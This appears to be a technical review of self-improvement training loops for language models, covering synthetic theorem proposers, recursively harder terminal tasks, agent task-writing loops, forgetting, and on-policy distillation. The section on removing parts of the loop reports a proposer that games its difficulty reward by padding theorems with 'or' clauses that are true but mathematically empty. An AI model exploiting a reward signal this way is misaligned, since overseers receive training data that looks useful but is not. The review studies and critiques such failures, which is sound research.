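*Goedel-Prover-V2* describes an eight-billion-parameter prover that beat the larger model on MiniF2F, a standard outside benchmark of formal mathematics problems, solving 84.6% within 32 attempts. Its training also included synthetic problems of increasing difficulty, introduced when progress on human-written ones levelled off. Because the training included other changes too, such as teaching the prover to correct its proofs using error messages from Lean, the score doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic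 problems.

### What happened when parts were removed

Bailey and colleagues ran four altered versions of the loop.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full loop | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer, no guide | Better than plain training, but worse than a trained proposer with no guide |
| No guide, and the proposer does not see the targets | No better than plain training |
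| Solver trained with CISPO, a method related to GRPO | Almost the same ceiling as CISPO without a proposer |

Showing the proposer the unsolved targets made the biggest difference. A proposer that didn't see them still wrote plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but practising on these did not help the solver prove more targets. The versions with and without the targets both lacked a guide, so the guide can't explain the difference between them. If the plain run's ceiling was about 60%, access to the targets accounts for roughly five of the seven points gained, and the guide for the rest. This loop therefore depended on a fixed set of human problems, even though the model wrote the practice theorems itself.

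After about 4 million generations without the guide, the proposer began producing many more theorems that the solver could prove, but nearly all had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times their usual length. A proof of "A or B or C" needs to establish only one of the three, so the proposer could probably adjust the difficulty by adding alternatives, without introducing any new mathematics.

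A validity gate would not have stopped this, because the theorems were true and Lean accepted their proofs. Chen and Li designed their more diverse proposer with the same drift towards artificial theorems in mind. The effect on the solver is less certain than the effect on the theorems. The full loop was ahead throughout the run, but its final lead of 1.6 points is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fits. Since the drift started late, a longer run might have shown a larger gap.

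Freezing the proposer prevents the drift but causes a shortage of tasks. The solver soon learned most of what the fixed proposer could offer, so the number of useful theorems fell and the loop increasingly resembled plain training. This version still beat plain training. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, also uses a fixed proposer when it trains on variations of a particular problem.

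The CISPO version failed because CISPO quickly reduced the solver's entropy, a measure of how much its outputs vary. Once the solver's attempts at a theorem were nearly identical, they tended to succeed or fail together, so most solve rates were close to 0 or 1. The proposer gets no reward at either extreme, so it stopped learning. In the full loop, the solver's update makes successful proofs more likely but skips any problem that the solver already proves in more than half its attempts. This puts less pressure on the solver to settle on one way of writing each proof, and its entropy stayed stable.

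Khatri and colleagues had found that CISPO gave one of the highest ceilings in ordinary mathematics training, but it was not the best method for the Lean targets, even without a proposer. So an update rule that works well on fixed data can be a poor choice for a loop whose proposer depends on varied attempts.

### Longer runs with other sources of feedback

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, ran a system called KITE for nine rounds. In each round, KITE estimates a model's weak skills from its mistakes, and the model writes 2,000 questions about those skills. The model then answers each question ten times, and KITE keeps 500 questions on which the answers disagree moderately, much as other loops select tasks in the learnable band. GPT-5 mini verifies the answers before training.

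A three-billion-parameter Llama model's scores on all four benchmarks rose every round, by gradually smaller amounts. Its average rose from 46.3 to 48.4 over the first five rounds. Training on the human-written questions alone gave an average of 47.5, so the synthetic questions added about one point. The four other models that Luo and colleagues tested for five rounds showed similar gains of 0.7 to 0.9 points over human data.

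In each round, KITE starts again from the original model and trains it to imitate the correct answers collected so far, including the human ones. Mistakes can therefore build up in the data but not in the weights, which probably makes collapse less likely. The steady improvement shows that the questions remained useful for nine rounds, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement-learning loops that update the same solver hundreds of times.

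He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, updated the same model over a long run, using rewards based on its confidence or the agreement among its answers. They had no proposer, and in their main experiments they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 fixed mathematics problems. Performance rose and then fell with all five kinds of reward. Even when they combined the most stable settings after extensive tuning, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

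They explain this with a simple calculation for the majority-vote reward. If p is the probability of the majority answer, fully optimising the model for that reward would change its odds, p/(1 − p), to

e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Actual updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. For example, if each update doubled the odds, an answer that started at 40% would rise to 57%, 73% and then 84% after three updates. As with Pu and colleagues' agreement reward, the answer becomes more likely whether or not it is correct.

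In a separate test, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its most likely answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

This result makes some of the earlier stability less reassuring. Pu and colleagues' gated solvers learned well from agreement, but they reported only about 500 steps. Their Python tasks may have been less prone to collapse than He and colleagues' mathematics problems, or the runs may have ended before a collapse. The timing of collapse also depends heavily on the model. With one set of deliberately aggressive settings, seven models collapsed between step 14 and step 195.

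The model remained stable for all 600 steps when trained on 128 or fewer problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that a small dataset changes the model's behaviour only on those problems, whereas a large one changes it more generally. A loop that keeps adding new tasks is closer to the large-dataset case, so it would probably lack the protection of a small dataset.

He et al. argue that outside checks such as Lean's are a better basis for long training, because a proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the solver improves. The 200-round run supports this, since its solver was still finding new proofs late in training. The version without a guide used the same checker, but its proposer still drifted into useless theorems. The checker can guarantee that a proof is correct, but training also requires some way to judge whether the theorem is worth proving.

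## Agent loops in which each round's tasks seed harder ones

In the Lean run, a list of unsolved theorems kept the proposer's work relevant. Systems that train agents often use seed tasks for this instead. The proposer takes a task that already works, keeps its goal and adds more to do, and the result becomes a seed for the next round. This produces long tasks cheaply, whereas writing one by hand can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. How much agents learn from the later rounds is less clear.

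### How one terminal task becomes the next

Li, Shi and colleagues call their system Recursive Synthetic Terminal Tasks, or RST. They began with 639 tasks based on recordings of real terminal sessions. Over fifteen rounds, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, turned these into 37,484 new tasks at about five cents each. Every rewrite follows the same steps:

1. The system scans the seed task's files and picks a suitable change from a list of 40, such as repairing a configuration file or tracing an error through a log.
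2. The model writes a plan that states what it will keep, what it will add, and at least four things to check, including whether the agent took a shortcut.
3. As in the earlier example of counting errors in logs, it extends the reference solution, then rewrites the tests and the instruction to match.
4. The system runs the solution and the tests in a fresh container. If they fail, the model gets up to two attempts at a repair.

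In a three-round pilot, 74% of candidate tasks passed validation when the model wrote the solution first and built on the previous round's tasks, compared with 42% when it wrote the instruction first and went back to the original tasks every round. Validation checks whether the parts of a task fit together, so these rates don't measure how much an agent learns from the tasks.

One family of tasks shows how the additions build up. The original task is to compare two pairs of JSON files with a command-line tool and save the results in three styles, and its reference solution has 10 lines. In round 1, the list of comparisons moves into a configuration file. The agent must read it, run every comparison and write a validation report, and the reference solution grows to 66 lines. By round 5, the configuration may contain mistakes, so the agent must run a checker, find the mistakes, correct the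 list and start again (219 lines). Round 10 adds a new comparison and a report that must satisfy a validator (264 lines). By round 15, the data files need repair too, and the agent must reconcile the expected and actual counts and pass the project's own tests (347 lines).

The core job in every task is comparing JSON files, but the later tasks differ from the first in more than length, because finding the fault in a configuration file takes a different skill from running a tool six times.

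### What "no ceiling" refers to

Li and colleagues report that the process shows "no ceiling" after fifteen rounds. The table gives the main evidence, with medians for the properties of individual tasks.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the reference solution | 67 | 374 |
| Commands it runs | 40 | 244 |
| Checks in the tests | 17 | 57 |
| Words in the instruction | 85 | 122 |
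| Valid tasks per 1,000 rewrites attempted | 552 | 530 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass@4 | 90% | 2.5% |
| Similarity to the closest task in the same round (0 to 1) | 0.22 | 0.46 |

Over RST's fifteen rounds, the tasks became much harder while the supply of valid ones hardly changed. But the same outside model wrote the tasks throughout, and no model learned anything between rounds, so the result can't show whether an agent would keep improving if trained for that many rounds.

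DeepSeek-V4-Pro could keep writing tasks that it almost never solved because it had more to work from as the writer than as the solver. When it writes a task, it starts from a working script and knows what it wants to add, but when it solves one, it gets only the instruction and the files. Adding a few lines to a 350-line script is far easier than producing the whole script. This is the same gap between setting and solving a task that, in theory, lets a closed loop generate useful data.

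The growth is also steady. The median solution gained an average of 22 lines per round over the whole run, and the median rewrite in round 15 still added 22. Those 22 lines are about a third of a round-1 solution but only 6% of a round-15 solution, so each new task differs proportionally less from its parent.

The rising similarity between tasks is a more direct sign of narrowing. Some of this similarity is probably harmless, because long scripts share a lot of routine code. However, only 218 of the 363 original tasks with descendants in round 1 still had any in round 15. Li and colleagues found almost no change in the mix of subject areas, but they labelled every task with its original ancestor's subject, so their measure can't show whether tasks with different ancestors have come to involve the same kind of work. By round 15 the pool had become less varied, though it had not collapsed,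 and the data don't show where that trend would stop.

### Why the later tasks are so hard

Length explains only part of the drop in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success. The partial credits show this, because they reveal how often a single attempt succeeded. A successful attempt passes every check and scores 1. If the average over all attempts is m and the average over failed attempts is f, the success rate s is

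s = (m − f) / (1 − f)

In round 1, m was 0.968 and f was 0.782, so about 85% of attempts succeeded. In round 15, the averages were 0.180 and 0.160, so only about 2.4% did. (The paper also gives the round-15 average as 0.170, which would make the success rate closer to 1.2%.)

If every command had the same chance of going right and one mistake ruined the attempt, a task with 6.1 times as many commands would have a success rate of 0.853^6.1, or about 38%. The actual rate was roughly sixteen times lower. To explain it under this model, the chance of a fatal mistake per command would also have to rise from about 0.4% to 1.5%. The model is crude because agents can recover from mistakes and don't follow the reference solution command by command, but the gap is large.

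In round 15, the model seems to have solved a very small number of tasks almost every time and the rest never, rather than failing at random. If every task had the same 2.4% success rate, four attempts would solve about 9% of them, but the reported pass@4 was only 2.5%. However, the published rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 tasks per round, so the final figure may depend on a single task.

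Consistent failure could mean that the solver lacks a skill or that it lacks information, and there is some reason to suspect missing information. The system rejects any instruction longer than 180 words, but the number of checks more than tripled. The median instruction had five words per check in round 1 and about two in round 15. RST's rules require that the instruction or the files reveal everything the tests check, but the model that wrote the task is also responsible for ensuring this. The reference solution's success proves that the task is possible, but it doesn't prove that the instruction is sufficient, because the model wrote the solution before the instruction and had access to the plan.

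Li and colleagues argue that the later tasks are better specified. As evidence, they report that the tests covered 42% of the instruction's requirements in the median round-1 task and 57% in round 15. But this coverage doesn't measure hidden requirements, because a test suite can cover everything in the instruction and still check something that an agent couldn't learn from the instruction or files.

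They also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro review the quality of some tasks, so it was judging its own work. The published scores cover only the highest-ranked tasks, 40 from round 1 and 10 from round 15. Its rating of the tasks' value rose from 4.3 to 4.9 out of 5, while its rating of the tests' fairness fell from 4.65 to 4.45.

The failed attempts provide better evidence that skill matters. They passed 78% of the checks on average in round 1, so most were near misses, but only 16% in round 15. A capable agent that had missed one unstated detail would normally pass far more than that. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in writing the tasks, passed at least 90% of the checks on 72% of the original tasks but on only 7% of the round 15 tasks.

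Lack of skill is therefore probably the larger cause. But a vague instruction could also mislead an agent from the start, and an early mistake could spoil every later stage. Either would produce the same low scores. Li and colleagues describe a tool that could help separate these explanations. It makes five versions of a task with the same container and solution but with instructions that range from a bare goal to a nearly complete list of requirements. If solvers did much better with the most detailed instructions, missing information would account for much of the difficulty.

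### What agents learned from the tasks

To test how well the tasks work as training material, Li and colleagues collected successful attempts by Qwen3.5 models and trained two of those models to imitate them. They compared attempts from one, two and three rounds of tasks. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over three test runs. Terminal-Bench Hard has 100 tasks from another synthetic collection. Long-Horizon Terminal Bench has 46 tasks that can take hundreds of steps, and gives partial credit.

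| Model and benchmark | Untrained | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, Terminal-Bench 2 | 41.2 ± 1.7 | 42.3 ± 4.7 | 44.6 ± 4.3 | 47.9 ± 2.3 |
| 27B, Terminal-Bench Hard | 22.7 ± 2.5 | 23.0 ± 1.7 | 27.3 ± 1.5 | 28.3 ± 0.6 |
| 27B, Long-Horizon | 18.1 ± 0.9 | 21.3 ± 0.9 | 22.0 ± 1.4 | 22.4 ± 0.4 |
| 122B, Terminal-Bench 2 | 43.8 ± 3.0 | 44.2 ± 1.3 | 47.9 ± 1.7 | 49.4 ± 1.1 |
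| 122B, Terminal-Bench Hard | 20.0 ± 1.0 | 21.3 ± 3.2 | 29.3 ± 2.1 | 30.0 ± 1.7 |
| 122B, Long-Horizon | 18.9 ± 1.2 | 20.1 ± 0.3 | 20.2 ± 0.6 | 23.6 ± 2.8 |

All six scores rose at every stage, which is good evidence that the tasks are useful. Whether the gains grow or shrink from stage to stage is much less clear. For the smaller model, the gains on Terminal-Bench 2 grew from 1.1 points to 3.4, but on the long-horizon test, where practice on long tasks should help most, they shrank from 3.2 points to about half a point. The larger model's biggest long-horizon gain came in the third stage. Most of these differences between neighbouring stages are small compared with the variation between test runs, and the standard deviations don't include variation from repeating the training.

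Each stage added more examples as well as harder ones. Training on an equal number of examples, all from round 1, would show whether the difficulty helped. The test covers only three rounds, far fewer than fifteen. Imitation needs successful attempts, which are scarce for the hardest tasks.

A separate comparison used the same amount of training text from RST and from each of five public datasets. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% on Terminal-Bench 2 after training on RST's data and 42.7% after training on the best public dataset. The tasks may not account for the whole difference, because RST's examples were attempts by Qwen3.5 models, and the model being trained was also a Qwen3.5 model, which may make those attempts easier to imitate.

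Reinforcement learning worked at least as well as imitation on two of the three benchmarks. Li and colleagues started again from the original 27-billion-parameter model and trained it using PPO, with rewards based on the tests. It reached 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, about two points below the model that wrote its tasks, and 32.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard. On the long-horizon test it reached 22.1%, slightly below imitation. During the run, the average reward rose from about 0.11 to 0.14, and the average attempt grew from about 20 turns to more than 30.

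This run used tasks from all fifteen rounds in shuffled order, so every batch mixed easy tasks with hard ones. The result shows that the collection as a whole is useful for reinforcement learning, but not that moving from easier rounds to harder ones helps or that the last rounds contributed anything.

### A model that writes its own agent tasks

In each round of *ClawLoop* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the same model writes the tasks, trains on them and diagnoses its own failures. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, works in OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives it a command line and a file system.

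During task synthesis, the model often writes a program that creates the task's files and calculates the answer from them. For example, the program might invent a list of orders and a product table, then compute the revenue for each category. As in Absolute Zero, the answer comes from running code. The model must also state any rule that can't be inferred from the files, such as how to round a number or break a tie. This requirement is meant to prevent the kind of hidden check that may affect RST.

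For other tasks, it groups the software tools of a professional field into skills and builds tasks that each require several skills. It can make a task harder by spreading the needed information across more files, or by introducing missing values and mismatched units. The current model then attempts each task eight times, and the task enters training only if between one and five attempts succeed.

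The model first learns to imitate its own successful attempts, then trains further with GRPO. For the diagnosis, it attempts a separate set of tasks and summarises where each failed attempt went wrong and why. The most common problems guide the next round's tasks. Each round therefore builds mainly on the previous round's diagnosis, rather than on its tasks as in RST.

The table compares the result with ClawGym, a pipeline that relies on stronger outside models and runs only once.

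| Benchmark | Untrained | ClawGym | ClawLoop, three rounds | ClawLoop's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 46.3 | 52.6 | 57.2 | 10.9 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | 69.3 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 7.6 |
| ClawGym-Bench | 67.6 | 61.9 | 68.4 | 0.8 |

Yang, Hao and colleagues describe the ClawGym-Bench gain as comparable to the other two, but it is less than a point and could easily be noise. When they used only one of the two ways of writing tasks, the model scored 67.2 or 67.8, almost the same as before training. Smaller Qwen models, with four and nine billion parameters, gained more than 11 points on the benchmark after training on ClawLoop's tasks, so it can measure improvement. The larger model may have had little left to learn from such tasks.

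Those smaller models also outperformed versions trained on ClawGym's data in all three benchmarks. But they learned by reinforcement learning and the ClawGym versions by imitation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task quality.

When Yang, Hao and colleagues varied the number of rounds, scores levelled off around the third round on Claw-Eval-Live and ClawGym-Bench but kept rising on SkillsBench. They suggest this is because SkillsBench covers more subjects. They used these results to choose three rounds for the main experiment, which may slightly inflate the final scores.

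They attribute the plateau to a shortage of new tasks at the right difficulty. The model wrote 1,024 candidate tasks per round, of which 66% were usable in round one, 46% in round two and 55% in round three. The average attempt took 5.6 turns in round one, 11.4 in round two and 8.7 in round three. This fits their account that the tasks became too hard in round two and the system then corrected itself, but three rounds are too few to show that it had settled on a good level of difficulty.

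The filter removes tasks that the model solves six or seven times out of eight. These tasks could have been useful, because GRPO still gets a signal from a group of attempts that mixes successes and failures. A wider filter would have supplied more tasks even if the task writing had not improved.

The effect of more rounds is hard to test because each round takes 2,375 GPU-hours, or about three days on 32 GPUs. Checking the difficulty of candidate tasks takes up 41% of this, more than the training itself, though the attempts made during these checks also serve as training data. Running 200 rounds would take about 20 months on the same hardware.

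Two tasks from ClawLoop's collection, both of which involve combining tables and producing reports, suggest what agents may gain from harder practice. The harder task took the model 2.5 times as many turns as the easier one (15 versus 6) but about seventeen times as much reasoning. The model spent six of the 15 turns checking its own output, and it correctly traced one apparent error to a fault in its checking script. These are only two examples, but they fit RST's evidence that a task can become much harder without a proportional increase in actions.

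### Aiming new tasks at new weaknesses

ClawLoop's scores don't show how much the diagnosis contributes. *Know What You Don't Know* (Yang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of feedback by running its system, EvoSyn, with and without it.

EvoSyn describes tasks by a list of controllable features, such as the user's goal, the relevant policy and the tools needed. After each round, a model examines the student's failures and can shift effort towards the features that cause them or add a new feature to the list. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 writes the tasks, and Qwen3-8B learns by imitating successful attempts at them.

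On CAR-Bench, which tests agents that control functions in a car, the untrained student succeeded on 40.0% of tasks. After one round, it reached 60.7% but still failed on tasks that required many changes to the car's settings. EvoSyn added the number of changes as a feature, wrote more of those tasks, and the score rose to 65.5%. The remaining failures were mostly on tasks that required looking up a lot of information before acting. EvoSyn made that a feature too, and the score rose to 72.6%.

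The third round added 7.1 points, more than the second round's 4.8, although the first added far more than either. Without feedback, the student started from the same 60.7%, rose to 62.7% and then fell to 61.3%, so more data alone did not help for long. In another test, a model that couldn't see the student's failures suggested six new features but missed the two that EvoSyn had added.

The later rounds helped most on CAR-Bench, where together they added 11.9 points, compared with between 4.1 and 6.5 points on three sets of customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ²-Bench. EvoSyn shows that a loop's gains need not shrink every round, but it ran for at most three rounds, too few to show how often a loop can find a new weakness worth targeting.

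A loop for agents that operate ordinary software from screenshots gives a different picture of feedback. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, first let the agent explore a program. GPT-5 then writes 256 tasks per round, using the previous round's tasks as seeds:

- If the agent usually succeeds at a task, GPT-5 adds further steps or skills.
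- If the agent sometimes succeeds, GPT-5 sets the same skills in a new situation.
- If the agent rarely succeeds, GPT-5 breaks the task into simpler ones.

GPT-5 mini judges the attempts from screenshots and changes in the program's state. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 94% of 288 attempts. The table shows success rates for UI-TARS-1.5, a seven-billion-parameter agent, in the slide editor LibreOffice Impress. Before training, the agent succeeded on 31.1% of the test tasks.

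| Practice tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New each round, matched to the agent's results | 34.2 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| New each round, without feedback | 29.8 | 33.6 | 36.4 |
| The same tasks throughout | 34.2 | 34.0 | 32.6 |

New tasks mattered, because the agent got worse when it kept practising on the old ones. Feedback also helped, but its advantage did not grow after round one. The agent with feedback led by 4.4 points after round one and by 4.3 after round three, as both agents improved by about the same amount between those rounds.

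In EvoSyn, by contrast, nearly all the later improvement depended on feedback. One possible reason for the difference is that Xue and colleagues give GPT-5 varied web documents, which may keep its tasks diverse even when it isn't given the agent's results. The two students were also trained differently, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation.

The loop doesn't seem to depend on GPT-5 being much stronger than the agent. In a one-round test on Impress, replacing GPT-5 with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, lowered the agent's score only from 30.8% to 29.5%. The UI-TARS agent could not write the tasks itself because its training for operating software had left it poor at following other instructions.

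### Using unfinished attempts as seeds

A loop can also get new tasks without a proposer. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) introduced ExIT, a method that saves the model's own attempts and uses them as starting points for new tasks. If the model writes a program that scores 0.6 out of 1, a later task may be to improve that program. A new version that scores 0.7 gains 0.1 of a possible 0.4, so it earns a reward of 0.25. A version that scores lower earns nothing. The improved program can then become a starting point too.

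ExIT keeps the starting points where rewards vary most across a group of attempts. When rewards are 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so this favours tasks the model solves about half the time. To keep the attempts diverse, ExIT sometimes tells the model to try a substantially different approach and gives unusual answers more weight in the update.

Jiang and colleagues compared ExIT with plain GRPO over three training runs. In each test, the model had several chances to revise its answers. On tasks that require a series of software calls, ExIT scored 76.4% and GRPO 73.5%. On MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions, ExIT scored 58.6% and GRPO 48.0%. The difference was smallest in mathematics, where ExIT scored 20.4% and GRPO 18.7%.

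Much of the benefit seems to come from task variety. A version that selected the most informative tasks but created no new ones trained on far fewer distinct tasks than plain GRPO. It scored 75.4% on software calls and 53.0% on MLE-bench, where its results varied by almost ten points between runs. Training on related tasks can also make a difficult task learnable. In a separate test, a seven-billion-parameter model made no progress on one competition when trained on it alone, but learned when two other competitions were included.

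ExIT avoids invalid tasks because the original task's verifier still applies and the model has already reached the starting point. But every task has the same goal as one in the original set, so the goals never become harder. The chains of seeds were also short. In mathematics, the average starting point was less than two revisions deep throughout training, although the trained models could still correct some answers after 16 revisions.

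### Losing older skills

A loop that moves on to new tasks may weaken what the agent learned from the old ones. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens whether agents change their weights, their stored skills, their memory or the sequence of steps they follow.

Their explanation uses a simple approximation. Suppose the agent's weights are already at a local optimum for the old tasks, and training moves them a small distance η in the direction g that helps with the new ones. The error on the old tasks then rises by about

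(η²/2) × gᵀHg

where H describes how sensitive the old tasks are to changes in each direction. Doubling the size of the step quadruples the damage, but a step in a direction that doesn't matter to the old tasks does no harm. Yu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing the weights that matter most to earlier tasks.

One of their experiments changes an agent's written procedure and leaves its weights alone. They developed a procedure on simple customer-service tasks, then had GPT-5.1 revise it repeatedly to fix failures on complex ones. The revised procedure succeeded on 41.8% of the simple tasks and 23.9% of the complex ones. When GPT-5.1 also had to preserve the main features of the original, the rates were 52.8% and 33.4%. Without that requirement, the procedure accumulated so many extra checks that it sometimes rejected good actions. The scores compare the two final revised procedures,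 so they show how much the requirement helped but not how much skill the agent lost during revision. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, which fails in different ways.

The computer-use loop provides more direct but mixed evidence. Xue and colleagues report gains without catastrophic forgetting. They found that about 80% of the model's weights barely changed, which may help preserve older skills. After training on Impress, the UI-TARS agent improved on four of the five other programs they tested and lost less than a point on the fifth.

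But when the same agent then practised with KAlgebra, a mathematics program, and later with Calc, a spreadsheet program, its Impress score fell from 40.7% to 36.7% and then to 33.9%, erasing about 70% of its original gain on Impress. Its average over all six programs still rose, from 23.9% to 25.9%. A second agent's Impress score also dropped during training on other programs, but partly recovered after practice with Writer, which is part of the same office suite.

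Some loops have the agent practice earlier material again. EvoSyn trains on the data from all its rounds, not just the latest, and an RST task usually includes the work required by the task that seeded it. Neither method protects abilities that the practice tasks never covered, and a benchmark of similar tasks would not show whether those abilities had been lost.

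## Gains as a student model nears its teacher

Several of these agent loops depend on a model stronger than the one being trained. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes RST's tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 writes EvoSyn's. If a student could learn only what its teacher can already do, its gains would shrink as it caught up, and further rounds would not help. Whether this happens depends on what the teacher supplies, which can be token-level targets, demonstrations or just tasks.

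With token-level targets, the student generates an answer and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. A student that met this target perfectly would match the teacher, so in principle the teacher's ability limits the student's.

A student trained on demonstrations imitates its teacher's solutions to tasks. If it perfectly imitated every attempt, including the failures, it would again only match its teacher. But most systems discard the failed attempts, so the student can surpass the teacher. If the teacher solves a task once in four attempts, the student trains only on the success and may learn to solve the task every time. This doesn't help with tasks that the teacher never solves.

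A teacher that supplies only tasks does not cap the student in this way, as long as something else checks the attempts. Training reinforces whatever passes the tests, including methods the teacher would not have used. The teacher still has to write tasks that are valid and hard enough, but RST showed that a model can write tasks it almost never solves.

### How the signal from token-level targets fades

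Researchers call training with token-level targets on-policy distillation when the student learns from its own outputs instead of the teacher's. In the version that *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes, the signal for each token the student writes is

log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

where both models have seen the same preceding text. (The system also limits the signal to between −1 and 1.) A positive signal makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Nothing checks the final answer, so a question that the student always gets wrong can still teach it something, whereas under GRPO it would teach nothing.

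Because the student picks tokens according to its own probabilities, the average signal at any position, before that limit applies, is

Σ S(v) × log(T(v)/S(v)) = −KL(S‖T)

where S(v) and T(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v, and the sum covers all possible tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. Once the two models agree, the signal for every token is log 1, or zero.

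Suppose the next word is either "add" or "subtract", and the teacher gives "add" a probability of 80%. If the student gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.22. At 70% it is 0.03, and at 80% it is zero. Reducing the gap from 30 points to 10 cuts the divergence to about an eighth of its earlier value, because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap when the two models nearly agree.

The signal measures agreement between the models, not correctness, so it cannot correct a mistake that both make. It can also disappear while the student is still much worse than the teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* reports distilling Qwen3-8B into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. When the models reasoned at length before answering, the students soon began failing to end their reasoning. The smallest ended its reasoning in 58% of training responses during the first five steps, but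 in only 11% during the next five. Once a response had run on, the teacher was also very unlikely to stop, typically assigning stopping a probability of at most one in ten million at any point, so it gave the student almost no signal to stop.

On three mathematics benchmarks, these students reached 76%, 46% and 34% of the teacher's accuracy, from the largest student to the smallest. Without lengthy reasoning, the figures were 92%, 74% and 55%. In both cases, validation scores did not clearly rise after the first steps of training, so the smaller students stopped improving well before they came close to their teacher.

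A student model can get worse by moving slightly towards a teacher that is better overall. For example, the teacher might start a problem with a substitution that the student cannot carry through. If the student copies only that first step, it does worse than it would with its own clumsier method. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) gives more weight to the teacher's choices that would help the student at its current ability. In theory, a small update then raises the student's reward or leaves it unchanged, and the student can surpass its teacher.

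*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes another way past the cap, which is to multiply the distillation reward by a factor above 1. This moves the student's target past the teacher, continuing in the direction from a reference model to the teacher. The method consistently beat standard distillation across several pairs of model sizes. It assumes that whatever made the teacher better than the reference model would still help if taken further.

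### Questions written to expose disagreement

If two models agree on familiar questions, new questions might reveal where they still differ. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, trained a proposer to find such questions. The proposer starts as a copy of the student. For each question it writes, the student answers and the teacher grades the tokens. The proposer's reward depends on two quantities at each token:

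- Disagreement is the divergence between the two models' probabilities, which the system scales so that it counts for at most 1.
- Compatibility is the total probability that the teacher gives to the student's own most likely tokens.

The system multiplies disagreement by compatibility. Suppose the teacher strongly prefers "multiply", which is among the student's most likely tokens but has a low probability. Disagreement is high, and if 95% of the teacher's probability falls on the student's most likely tokens, the score is close to 0.95. If the teacher instead prefers a word outside those tokens, disagreement is still high but compatibility might be only 0.05. The student could learn little from this because the later update adjusts only its most likely tokens.

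The reward adds up these scores over the response, with penalties for long responses and repetitive questions. It can be computed without knowing the correct answers. After the proposer is trained, the system filters its questions, and the student learns from them by ordinary on-policy distillation.

One round worked well for some student-teacher pairs and poorly for others. In mathematics, it closed between 81% and almost 100% of the gap. On τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, a Qwen3-4B agent rose from 14.4% to 41.9%, close to its teacher's 43.3%. But in programming, a 3-billion-parameter student closed only 12% of the gap to a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

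Sun and colleagues ran three rounds on programming with one student-teacher pair, a Qwen3-4B student and a Qwen3-30B-A3B teacher. After each round, they trained the proposer against the updated student, generated new questions and continued the distillation. The teacher stayed fixed. The table shows average scores on three programming benchmarks.

| | Average score | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
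|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.03 | | 0% |
| Round 1 | 40.53 | 11.50 | 43% |
| Round 2 | 40.82 | 0.29 | 44% |
| Round 3 | 40.97 | 0.15 | 45% |
| Teacher | 55.6 | | 100% |

The last two rounds together added less than half a point, even though Sun and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each round. They suggest that the first round used up most of the easily accessible signal. As the student came to resemble the teacher, questions with both high disagreement and high compatibility would have become harder to find. They call this a hypothesis because they did not report how either quantity changed between rounds.

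The student stopped improving while it was still almost 15 points below its teacher, so agreement between the two is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The four-billion-parameter student may also be too small to reproduce the larger model's way of solving problems. Its size does not limit it to a score of 41, however, because the same student averaged 45.3 on the same benchmarks after one round with a different teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

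Another possibility is a mismatch between the two models. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a large difference between student and teacher can turn the training signal into noise, and that the strongest teacher is not necessarily the most effective. Such a mismatch would explain why the student learned more from the weaker teacher, whose average was only 46.8.

Measuring disagreement and compatibility after each round would help separate these explanations. If disagreement fell to near zero, the student would have used up the signal. If disagreement stayed high but compatibility was low, mismatch would be more likely. If both stayed high and scores did not rise, the student might lack capacity, or the teacher's preferences might not lead to better programs.

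Changing the training would further test whether the student's capacity is the limit. If the round-three student improved with the weaker teacher, or through reinforcement learning with program tests, it must have had spare capacity. If it did not improve but a larger student trained the same way did, limited capacity would be the better explanation.

### When the student becomes the next teacher

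A fixed teacher may run out of things to teach, so some systems replace it after every round. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that teach themselves this way. The teacher and student start each round as the same model, but the teacher also sees a summary of a completed attempt at the task, including a plan, important actions and mistakes to avoid. The student learns to make the same choices as the teacher without seeing the summary, then becomes the teacher for the next round.

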